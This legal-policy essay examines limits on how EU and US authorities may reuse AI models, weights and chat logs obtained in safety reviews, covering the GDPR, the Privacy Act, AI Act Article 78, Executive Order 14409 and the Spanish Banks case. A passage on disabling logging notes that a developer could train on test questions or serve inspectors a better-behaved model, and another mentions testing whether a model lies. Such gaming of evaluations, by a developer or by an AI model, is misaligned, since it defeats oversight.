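The EDPB's position is stronger. Hamburg's point about tokens concerns how a model stores text, which makes no difference to someone whose phone number appears in the output. Germany's federal data protection authority also accepted, when it opened a consultation on AI models, that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word (BfDI, 2025). *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position, in which whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output. The EDPB's later guidelines on anonymity also consider each holder's means of identifying people, so the EDPB's and VISCHER's approaches may be converging.

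Of all the holders of a model, a government reviewer is among the most likely to be able to extract personal data from it. The reviewer may have the weights, skilled staff, plenty of computing power and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests for private details. A model that is anonymous for a chatbot's ordinary users could therefore contain personal data when a reviewer holds it.

Memorised personal data is a weak basis for limiting what a government does with a model. It would be strange if the legality of using a model to write hacking tools depended on whether it had memorised a few phone numbers, and the limit would disappear if the developer removed them. The EDPB's opinion says that the GDPR doesn't apply to a model's operation when the model is anonymous and running it involves no personal data. On the compatibility test, the opinion says only that it may be relevant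 to AI models, and leaves the assessment to national authorities.

### A purpose limit for the model itself

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal to tie a model to the purposes of its training data would close this gap. In *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (2024), they propose that developers state a model's purposes in advance and that these purposes bind the model throughout its life. The limit would still apply after the model changed hands, even if nobody could extract personal data from it.

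The first objection to a strict rule is that it would block many models, including harmless ones. Funta and Kohlenz, in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, point out that companies rarely collect records such as purchase histories to train models, and frequently want to reuse data they already have. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier could answer that the rule is meant to block such models, since people who gave their data to a hospital or a shop never agreed to the reuse. This answer is weaker for text from the public internet, which millions of authors wrote for many different purposes.

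It is also difficult to specify a purpose for a frontier model because it has so many uses. A stated purpose of "general assistance" would exclude almost nothing, while a narrower list would be out of date within weeks or forbid uses that everyone likes.

Both objections are weaker against a limit based on why a model was handed to a government reviewer. The part of the proposal worth keeping is that the limit stays with the model, so an agency could not lift it by copying the model, changing its weights or passing it to a ministry. The GDPR doesn't create such a limit, so another law would have to, and someone would have to check what the agency ran.

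### The American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 5(1)(b). For federal agencies, the closest law is the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts the disclosure of records about individuals without their written consent. The Act leaves two large gaps in the case of the visa search. It covers only US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so it mostly doesn't protect the people an immigration agency would be looking for. It also applies only to systems from which an agency retrieves records by name or another personal identifier, and a safety agency that searches its logs by topic may not have such a system.

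Where the Act does apply, it has many exceptions. Staff within the same agency may see a record if they need it for their duties, and a whole federal department can count as one agency. A civil or criminal law-enforcement body can obtain records if its head asks in writing and specifies the records and the investigation. This exception could cover a request for records on the one violent suspect, and perhaps on a list of named visa holders.

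The Privacy Act's broadest exception is for "routine use", which need not be frequent. An agency may disclose a record for a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected the record, if it has announced that use in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and allowed 30 days for comments. Unlike the GDPR, the Act doesn't list factors for judging compatibility, and agencies have written very broad routine uses. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), a federal appeals court required "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the purpose of collection and the purpose of disclosure. There is little convergence between finding dangerous requests and finding expired visas. But a person affected may have no way of learning that the disclosure happened, and people without citizenship or permanent residence generally can't sue under the Act. A separate, stricter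 law covers tax returns.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 applies at an earlier stage, by restricting what the company may disclose. A service it covers may not voluntarily give the government the contents of customers' communications, or records about customers, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include consent and emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, but not safety research. The government needs legal process to compel disclosure, and in practice it needs a warrant for content.

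If the Act covers chatbots, it would be a serious obstacle to American safety reviews. Companies give the government's AI testing centre access by voluntary agreement, and it would be illegal for them to voluntarily hand over a week of customers' chats without the users' consent. Companies might argue that their terms of service provide that consent.

Whether the Act covers chatbots is uncertain, because Congress wrote it for email and rented computers. It protects two kinds of service:

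- **Electronic communication services** let users send or receive messages. A chatbot user does send messages, but to the company's own machine. The Act lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its disclosure, so a company that counts as the recipient could consent by itself.
- **Remote computing services** store or process data for the public. This describes a chatbot better, but the protection for content applies only if the provider may not access it for any purpose beyond storage and processing. A company that trains models on its customers' chats may fail this condition.

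So a company that uses chats more freely for its own purposes could also be freer to hand them to the government, which is surely the wrong way round. OpenAI's policy of requiring legal process except in emergencies gives users some of the same protection, but OpenAI can change it.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant. For decades, courts held that people lose this protection for records they share with a company. The Supreme Court began to narrow that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case about phone-location records from a mobile network, and narrowed it further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026.

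After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant ordering Google to identify phones that had been nearby. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) quotes the Court's holding that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location records, even when police demand them from a technology company. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) explains that this expectation applied even though Google held the records and police sought only two hours of data.

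*Chatrie* concerned location data, so it doesn't settle the status of chat logs. But a conversation about an illness or a failing marriage seems at least as private as a phone's presence near a bank. The warrant resembled the two requests for chat logs in that police began with a feature of the records and looked for the people behind them. Whether such a warrant can be specific enough is still open. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, the justices left lower courts to decide whether this one was.

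Even a broad reading of *Chatrie* would not restrict most secondary use, because the ruling concerns police demands for a company's records. A safety agency that receives logs under an agreement may not have demanded anything, and courts have generally not treated a later transfer to another agency, such as an immigration agency, as a new search. The Stored Communications Act has a similar limit because it binds the service provider, not the agency that ends up with the chats. American law therefore mainly protects data at the point of collection. This works reasonably well if the government never gets the logs, but badly for a safety review, which begins with the government receiving them.

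### Secrets that aren't about people

European law does more to keep protecting data after it moves, but it covers only data about people. Neither the GDPR nor the American Privacy Act protects information about companies as such. The German test is also based on individuals' rights over their own information.

Data protection law covers only personal data, which leaves out most of what a developer would fear losing. An industry ministry could pass the methods in a training log to a domestic rival without touching anyone's personal data. A defence ministry could run the weights to look for flaws in a foreign power grid, and the users whose chats the law protects would have no grounds for complaint under it.

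## What may the European Commission do with a model it has inspected?

The AI Act partly fills this gap because its confidentiality rule covers trade secrets as well as personal data. It is less clear whether the rule also limits what officials do with those secrets. This question became practical on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained powers to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to inspect the models.

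### The powers in force since August

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can request the technical documentation that developers must keep, and any further information it needs to assess whether they comply with it. For example, developers of the most capable models must track serious incidents, so the Commission could perhaps ask for a week of chat logs to check that a company isn't missing any.

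*Article 92* (European Commission, 2026) lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model directly, but the Office must first consult the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. It may do so to check compliance when documents requested under Article 91 aren't enough, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A request under either article must state its purpose, and a request for access to a model must also give reasons.

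A developer that refuses access or gives false information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can use the findings as the Act intends, to require new safeguards or have the developer withdraw the model from the European market.

According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may turn to its formal powers, including evaluations, if these talks don't resolve its concerns. Companies will probably hand over a good deal without a formal request. The duty to state a purpose doesn't apply to such talks, so a careful company would ask the Office to state its purpose in writing.

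### How deep the access can go

The detailed rules are in European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, as Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) notes. To inspect a model, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the components it wants, the technical means and the deadline. It can demand:

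- use of the model through an interface
- the source code and the weights
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and possibly more.

Access to the system's state would presumably let a reviewer stop a model partway through an answer, read its activations, alter them and see whether the answer changes. The Commission can also order the kind of employee-level access that critics say OpenAI promised its assessors but didn't deliver.

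The regulation doesn't specify whether the Commission would receive a copy of the model's weights or access them on the company's servers, so the decision ordering access would have to. This may be the decision's most important detail for purpose limitation, because a developer that hands over a copy can't later end the Commission's access, as it could on its own servers.

The implementing regulation requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". This is looser than Article 78 of the Act, which allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary. The Act ranks above the implementing regulation, so the stricter standard should prevail. If one layer of activations is enough to test whether a model is lying, as in Goyal and colleagues' simulated audits, the Commission would struggle to justify demanding all the weights for that test.

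### The rules for outside experts

The AI Office will probably need outside help. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can recruit experts through a public call, from a standing list, through ordinary procurement, or directly from the scientific panel that advises it on AI.

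When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contract with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. These criteria could count against the most experienced assessors, such as METR and Apollo Research, which have agreements with the companies they assess. The regulation doesn't exclude experts with these ties outright, but a developer can cite the ties when objecting to an expert.

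Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols. They must also follow Article 78's rules on necessity and deletion, and the EU treaties' duty of professional secrecy. None of the provisions written for them expressly limits how they may use what they learn. An expert who learns how a company filters its training data may not tell anyone, but the regulation has no explicit rule against using that knowledge in the expert's next job.

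The regulation is stricter with the developer's own advisers. If the Commission sends a developer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, the developer can ask to see the evidence. The file may contain other companies' secrets, such as in a complaint from a business that builds products on the model, so the developer gets redacted documents. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts normally see the full versions. These advisers may use the documents only for that case or for related proceedings under the AI Act. If they take a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents.

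So the Commission has properly restricted how people defending a developer may use the information they see, but it has not done the same for the experts it sends to inspect a developer. Those experts may see far more, including the model's weights, and the same clause would have suited them well.

The regulation's other protections for company secrets concern disclosure. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission may not disclose business secrets unless the rules allow it, but it can make a company justify its secrecy claims document by document. If the company does not justify a claim, the Commission may treat that document as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest, after giving the company at least a week to object.

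A developer also can't use its right to see the file to find out who else has asked for its material, because the right doesn't cover the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities. If an interior ministry had written to ask for the chat logs, the developer wouldn't see the letter.

### Turning off the developer's logs

The European Commission may also require a developer to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access to the model, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

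There are good reasons for this power. A developer that can read the test questions can train the model on them, or work out which account belongs to the inspectors and give that account a better-behaved version of the model. Even a list of the layers an inspector examined may reveal what the inspector suspects. Some questions could also contain secret information about weapons.

But the developer's log may be the only record of the inspection that the Commission doesn't control. Suppose an official uses a version of the model without safeguards to write hacking tools, or to find out what the model has memorised about a journalist. With logging off, the developer can't discover this, and a court investigating later will have to rely on the Commission's own records. The implementing regulation doesn't require the Commission to keep such records or show them to anyone. Data protection law requires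 EU institutions to be able to show that they handle personal data lawfully, but it doesn't cover the writing of hacking tools when no personal data is involved. A company can sue the Commission for damages if the Commission misuses its secrets, but it has to prove the misuse.

Unlogged access is also a security risk. Companies log access to their weights partly to catch thieves, and an account with an employee's access and no log would be very attractive to a spy.

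Developers can cite the words "to the extent necessary" to argue for a narrower order. The Commission could hide the content of its questions but leave a record of when the inspectors connected, how heavily they used the model, and whether anyone copied the weights. That would protect most tests nearly as well. A third party could also hold a sealed, tamper-evident log until the evaluation ended. The regulation allows such arrangements but does not require the Commission to use them.

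### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

If the Commission's conduct during an inspection is hard to check, the rules on what it may do afterwards matter more. The main rule is the Act's confidentiality article, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Article 78*.

| Paragraph | Main rule | Effect on secondary use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone who applies the Act must respect confidentiality, to protect trade secrets, investigations, security and legal proceedings | No express limit |
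| 2 | Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must secure it, and must delete it once its purpose no longer requires it | Limits what they hold and for how long |
| 3 | Authorities must consult the national authority that supplied confidential information before disclosing it | Little, since consultation isn't consent |
| 4 | Confidentiality doesn't affect rights and duties to exchange information, or duties under national criminal law to provide it | Keeps gateways in other laws open |
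| 5 | The Commission and member states may share confidential information with foreign regulators under confidentiality arrangements | A gateway with no use bar |

Paragraph 1 requires secrecy for source code and other trade secrets, with exceptions such as whistleblowing. It also mentions "public and national security interests" as something secrecy should protect, which doesn't give officials permission to use a company's secrets for national security.

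The closest thing to a purpose limit is the deletion duty in paragraph 2, because an agency can't search logs for expired visas once it has deleted them. But the paragraph doesn't expressly forbid that search before deletion, which could be a long time coming. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, up to ten if it keeps taking steps in its investigation, and longer if the case goes to court. It could argue that it needs the evidence throughout.

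Paragraph 3 gives the company no say in disclosure, but adds protection for police, border and immigration authorities. The regulator must consult these authorities before disclosing information about certain high-risk AI systems they use, if disclosure would endanger security. The paragraph keeps AI regulators from exposing police secrets, but it does not protect chatbot users whose logs the police want.

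If an immigration ministry asked the AI Office for everyone's chats, the Office should refuse under paragraph 1, regardless of data protection law, because the ministry has no role in applying the Act. The police request for one suspect's chats could have a better chance under paragraph 4, if national criminal law requires someone to provide them. The EU treaties protect the Commission's files, so national police can't simply seize them, but a national regulator that holds the same information doesn't have that protection.

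Under paragraph 5, a foreign regulator has to guarantee an adequate level of confidentiality but doesn't have to promise anything about use. An agency could keep a model's weights secret and still run them to plan an espionage operation.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. A companion proposal on personal data is still under negotiation. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Articles 78, 91 and 92 did not change. But the amendments added an explicit bar on use in a nearby provision.

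The new Article 75a gives the AI Office powers over some AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots rather than the models they run on. The Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. It can enter business premises and copy records. Under paragraph 8, in the version on EUR-Lex, information collected under the article "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation".

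The bar doesn't extend to information that the Commission collects about models under Articles 91 and 92. If a company makes both a model and the chatbot that runs on it, whether an express use bar covers its chat logs could depend on which article the official cites in the request. The weights, which are much more dangerous than the logs, would normally have no such bar. This strange result may be an accident of drafting, since the amendments dealt with systems and didn't change the chapter on models.

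"The purpose of this Regulation" is also broad. The aims in Article 1 include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, promoting the uptake of AI, and supporting innovation. Searching logs for expired visas would clearly fall outside these aims. An official who wanted to share a training method with European start-ups could try to argue that this supports innovation, although Article 78 would still protect the trade secret.

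One recital in the amendments is stricter. Where the AI Act overlaps with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This recital concerns AI in large platforms and search engines, and recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding by themselves.

Other provisions let authorities share information about models. A national regulator that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, without information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office for it. The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain information that the national regulator holds if they need it for their own work. The old version covered only certain high-risk systems. An equality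 body might use such information to investigate discrimination, a secondary use that few people would oppose. Article 78's secrecy rule applies to each recipient.

Article 2 of the Act doesn't affect member states' powers over national security, so if the information reaches a national intelligence service, the Act doesn't restrict what the service does with it.

### How other EU laws limit use

EU competition law has an explicit purpose limit, which Article 78 lacks. Under Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003, which governs the Commission's investigations of cartels and abuses of market power, information the Commission collects may be used only for the purpose for which it was acquired. A separate paragraph of Article 28 covers secrecy. Law Insider's *Professional secrecy* reproduces the matching purpose limit for the wider European Economic Area.

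The regulation also lets competition authorities exchange evidence, but only for applying competition law and only on the subject for which the sender collected it. *Exchange of information*, from Hungary's competition authority (GVH), describes a further condition for using that evidence to punish individuals. The sender's law must provide for similar penalties, or the sender must have protected individuals' rights of defence as much as the receiver's law requires when it collected the evidence. This condition resembles the German test of hypothetical re-collection because it stops an authority from using another authority to get evidence that its own rules would have denied it.

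Two newer laws on technology companies also have use clauses:

- **The Digital Markets Act** covers the largest digital platforms. Article 36, as Better Regulation reproduces it, names the permitted uses. Officials may use what a platform reports about planned takeovers for this Act and for European and national merger rules. They may use its reports on how it profiles consumers for this Act and for the GDPR. A separate paragraph forbids disclosure.
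- **The Digital Services Act** lets the Commission and national regulators demand data from very large platforms. Under Article 40, they may use that data only to monitor and assess compliance with the Act.

Articles 78, 91 and 92 contain no explicit rule on whether the Commission may use the information it obtains for other purposes, and this omission supports two opposite readings. The Commission could argue that the omission was deliberate, because EU legislators wrote a limit on use for AI systems in 2026 and left models out. A developer could reply that secrecy in EU law already includes such a limit, and its best authority is a case about Spanish bank charges.

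### The Spanish Banks case

From March 1987, the Commission sent questions to several Spanish banks as part of a competition inquiry. A year later, the banks and their trade association notified some agreements to the Commission, hoping it would clear or exempt them. The rules required the Commission to send copies of important documents to the national authorities. Spain's competition authority then brought its own case against the banks under a 1963 Spanish law, and the banks objected that the authority was relying on what they had told the Commission.

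The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of 16 July 1992* (1992) held that national authorities could not use answers to the Commission's questions as evidence in their own competition cases, whether under European or national rules. Regulation 17, the law in force at the time, limited the use of those answers to "the purpose of the relevant request or investigation". Spain argued that its authority could use them anyway because European and Spanish competition rules had the same aims. The Commission accepted their use under the European rules but not the Spanish ones.

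The Court based this partly on companies' rights of defence. A company can't defend itself properly if it answers questions for one purpose and authorities then use the answers against it for another. The Court also relied on professional secrecy. In its view, secrecy forbids disclosure and also prevents authorities that lawfully hold secret information from using it for a different reason unless a provision expressly allows them to.

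That interpretation would bring Article 78 close to a purpose limit. The part of the ruling about notifications also supports such a limit, because the Court restricted how notifications could be used even though Regulation 17 had no clause doing so. The banks had volunteered information in return for protection from some fines, and the Court held that national penalties based on it would undermine that bargain. A developer that volunteers material in a compliance dialogue could make a similar argument, although the AI Office hasn't offered it the same protection.

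The Court would probably find some limit on use in Article 78, particularly for material that a company supplied in response to a request with a stated purpose, but this isn't certain. The argument from rights of defence would be weaker than it was for the Spanish banks, because they faced penalties and a developer whose model ends up in a defence laboratory may face none. The new bar on use for AI systems also makes the lack of one for models look more deliberate.

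### Using information only as a lead

The Court held that Spanish officials did not have to undergo "acute amnesia" about what they had read. They could use the information as a hint when deciding whether to open a case, as long as they then established the facts with evidence obtained under national law.

This is derivative use, and there are practical reasons for the Court's compromise. An official can't unlearn that a cartel exists, and a ban on ever investigating it would give companies a reason to confess everything to the Commission to gain immunity from national authorities. Making the authority start again also restores some protection, because it must use its own powers and respect their limits.

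Derivative use is hard to prove, as the dates of the Spanish case suggest. According to a file published by CNMC, Spain's competition authority, which appears to be from this case, officials made inquiries in 1987 and opened proceedings on 29 September 1988. The banks had notified their agreements that March. These dates are equally consistent with the banks' suspicion that the notification prompted the case and with the authority finishing work it had already begun.

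Suppose a national regulator investigating a hiring tool gets a training log from the AI Office and notices that the developer trained the model on stolen medical records. If the regulator also enforces data protection law, the Spanish Banks rule would stop it from using the log as evidence in a data protection case, but it could still open the case and demand the developer's records under its own powers.

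The rule is stricter about tips to outsiders. The Court held that the information must stay inside the authorities that received it, so they may not pass it to other national authorities. An analyst who phones the immigration agency with an address from the chat logs would break that rule, even without sending the logs. Only the authority that lawfully holds the information may follow leads from it.

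A ban on using information as evidence works best when the secondary use ends in a formal case, because the company can then see what the authority relies on and ask a judge to exclude it. Many of the uses that developers fear never lead to a case. A ministry that learns how a company filters its training data can pass the method to a domestic firm, and an intelligence service that finds a way to switch off a model's refusals can use it, without either having to present evidence.

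## What limits the US government when it tests a model before release?

The nearest US equivalent to Article 78 is a seven-page document that the White House has discussed with some AI companies but refuses to publish. A developer dealing with the European Commission, by contrast, can read Article 78 and argue about what it leaves out.

The document implements Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order is public, so it is the best guide to what the secret terms should cover.

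### The wording of the order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order by President Trump, gives several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer can use the framework to ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" and, if so, to give the government access for up to 30 days. The access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

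Unlike Article 78, the order therefore lists use separately from secrecy. (The sentence could also cover only the use of intellectual property, which would be narrower.) But the order doesn't specify any permitted or forbidden uses. Whether an agency may run a tested model to plan a cyberattack depends on what the people who wrote the framework thought appropriate.

The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order has no rule for any copies, notes or test results the government still holds after that.

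Other parts of the order make a narrow purpose harder to defend, because Trump also wants agencies to use these models. Homeland Security must help federal agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse, since named Gold Eagle, to find and fix software flaws with help from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American military and intelligence systems. The Congressional Research Service also describes a memorandum Trump signed three days after the order, on making the most advanced models widely available to national security staff.

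The order doesn't specify whether an agency that receives a model for testing can then use it for cyber defence, or must first buy access like any other customer. Suppose the agency finishes testing and keeps using the model to look for security holes in a hospital's network. A developer might call that secondary use, but the agency could reply that cyber defence is one of the order's stated aims.

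After consulting other officials, the NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it. One good reason to choose the NSA is that few other agencies could tell a dangerous hacking model from a mediocre one, but the NSA is also one of the agencies with the most use for such a dangerous model.

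Three clauses in the order weaken the protection it offers. The order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, so the framework depends on consent. It leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, so a use requirement can't stop an agency from doing what a statute already allows. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit scheme, because the order cites no statute that would allow one. The lack of a statute protects developers from compulsion, at least formally. It also means that Congress hasn't attached any conditions to the review, whereas the law that gives the European Commission its powers also contains the confidentiality rule, the deletion duty and the fines.

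### What is known of the framework

The White House confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials went through the final version with industry on 4 August. The AI Now Institute lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the other companies entitled to see the details.

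Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people familiar with those meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It excludes models whose weights are public. During the review period, only some employees could access a model, which would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several offices would take part.

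Axios doesn't specify whose employees or whose environment, so it is unclear whether the government would hold its own copy of the model.

Like other safeguards against leaks, these measures do little to stop authorised staff from using the model for other purposes. To check a purpose limit, someone would have to record what each user asked the model to do and compare it with a list of permitted purposes. The logs may also include these requests, but the sources mention only records of who had access.

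Spreading the review across several offices makes it harder for one official to hide a bad decision, but it also lets more people with other jobs see the model.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. This is good data minimisation, but it would miss dangers that arise during development, which was Apollo Research's argument for embedding evaluators.

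### The lawsuit over the secret terms

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the group's reasons, including the administration's record of retaliating against an AI company that had refused some uses of its technology.

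The White House's science office quickly produced 132 pages, but almost all of the substance was blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The pages did confirm that the office's director and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides then agreed on a shorter list of documents, including the framework itself, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises its index of 30 records, 60 pages in all:

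- **The framework**, seven pages, dated 31 July.
- **A draft executive order on AI security**, seven pages, dated 24 May. The government cites it as the record on its legal authority.
- **28 messages to AI companies**, 46 pages, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model.

The government argues that releasing the records could gravely damage national security. It may be right about some of them. A list of companies that hold an unreleased hacking model would help a thief, and a foreign developer might learn from a published threshold what the NSA can measure.

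This reason for secrecy seems weaker for a clause on what American officials may do with a model. If the framework forbids using a tested model for surveillance, publishing that rule would tell an adversary very little. The government says it can't separate even one releasable passage from the rest. In August, a White House official defended the secrecy on different grounds, telling Axios that the administration doesn't have to broadcast something just because it is unclassified. By October, the government was relying on the exemption for classified information.

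It also cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a ground for withholding the framework and the messages. The Act also limits the government to using the cyber-threat information that companies share under it for listed purposes, mainly cybersecurity, preventing serious harm and prosecuting certain crimes. If the government believes the Act lets it withhold these records from the public, it should accept that the limits on use apply to them too, though a list of trusted partners probably does not count as threat information.

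According to the index, the government drew the names of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that AI companies had submitted for national security purposes. A White House office therefore holds lists of who buys from competing AI companies. The lists help officials decide which hospital or bank should get a model first, but they would be equally useful to an official who wanted to steer customers towards a favoured company.

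Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and the right have also asked for publication of the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes that outsiders still don't know, among other things, who may see the framework and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

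### What is an unpublished limit worth?

In the best case, the framework would permit officials to use a model only to measure its hacking ability. An analyst could still use a version with reduced safeguards to break into a foreign telephone network.

Someone first has to notice that the analyst broke the framework. If the analyst works in a classified environment, the developer probably can't see the prompts. A colleague might see them, but would recognize the violation only if they had read the framework.

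Enforcing these limits also requires someone to complain. The developer can't sue under the executive order, because the order creates no enforceable right. If the company also signed a contract, it could perhaps sue for breach, but the usual remedy against the federal government is money, and the company would struggle to put a price on one misuse of its model. The government could also argue that the evidence is a state secret. The company may be reluctant to complain at all, because it will want approval for its next model in a few months, perhaps from the same officials.

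People who aren't party to the deal are in a worse position because they can't read the clause. They include customers named on one of the lists and people whose data an agency sifts with a tested model.

An unpublished limit can still be useful. Most officials follow written rules, and an NSA lawyer who objects to a plan has a stronger case with a clause to quote. An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency, could check compliance without publishing anything. Congress could also demand to see the framework, and several senators have written to ask about it. But outsiders can't tell whether the framework's limit is strict or loose, or whether it contains one at all.

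The secrecy meant to protect the companies also hides the limits on the government. Publishing only the permitted uses, while keeping the tests and the partners' names secret, would solve much of this problem with little harm to security.

### The testing agreements

The framework added to older arrangements with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with NIST, the centre's parent body, giving it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed in May 2026.

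Public accounts of these agreements describe who gives access and when, but don't mention any terms on use. Such terms may well exist, since developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, and a company's lawyers would be unlikely to allow that without asking for some. How any such terms fit with the August framework isn't public either. If an agreement is stricter or looser than the framework, an NSA analyst working with the centre might be unsure which applies.

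Reviewers who test a model may also learn a lot about it beyond how it behaves. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the new framework could face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and safety tests. The executive order refers to access to "models", so a company could dispute whether the order's use requirements cover its answers. The order does not mention users' chats.

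Reusing the test copy would hurt some companies more than others. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that, around the time of the May agreements, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several others signed contracts that let the Pentagon use their models on classified systems. If the Pentagon can already run a company's model under contract, it gains little by misusing the test copy, except perhaps a version with fewer refusals. It could gain more by misusing Anthropic's test copy, because Anthropic had refused to sell its model for every lawful use.

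### Reviewers with other jobs

A purpose limit is harder to keep when the reviewer has more than one purpose, and the departments that Trump asked to design the framework all have several.

| Part of government | Role in reviewing models | Other work that could use them |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, part of the Defense Department | Helps build the classified tests and decides which models are covered | Foreign surveillance, code-breaking, cyber defence |
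| Rest of the Defense Department | Advises on which models are covered | Military operations, buying AI systems |
| Commerce Department | Runs the testing centre, advises on the framework | Export controls, promoting American industry |
| Homeland Security | Helps design the framework through its cybersecurity agency | Immigration enforcement, defending civilian networks |
| Treasury | Helps design the framework, leads the clearinghouse | Sanctions, tax collection |

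Even officials acting in good faith may carry what they learn from testing a model into other work, which can cause trouble. An official who learns that a model is very good at finding flaws in routers will remember it in a later meeting about a foreign government's routers.

Three disputes from 2026 show how these roles conflict. No account of them shows that an agency took a model, log or test result from a safety review and used it for another purpose. The disputes matter because they affect how freely a developer can negotiate limits and how far it can trust those limits.

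#### The export-control order

On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign users from Anthropic's two newest models. The company can't check its users' nationality at scale, so everyone lost access until 1 July. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power to treat frontier AI as a security asset but no coherent rules on when to use that power.

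Two weeks after the order, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company told the government who the partners were. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default" (quoted in RANE, 2026). By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch.

There was a real security case for the action against Anthropic. The company had announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and strangers who get access to such a model through a flaw can do damage in days. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a very critical account by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that the action may have been legitimate. If the department had acted on something its own testers found, that would arguably have been a proper use of a safety test.

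The order made the scheme less voluntary. A developer's main protection in a voluntary scheme is that it can refuse terms it dislikes, but Commerce has shown that it can take a company's best models off the market in a day. A developer that asks the same department for a strict use bar, or for the right to read the access logs, now has to consider how the department will view the request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, likewise describes the scheme as an involuntary system of approval in practice.

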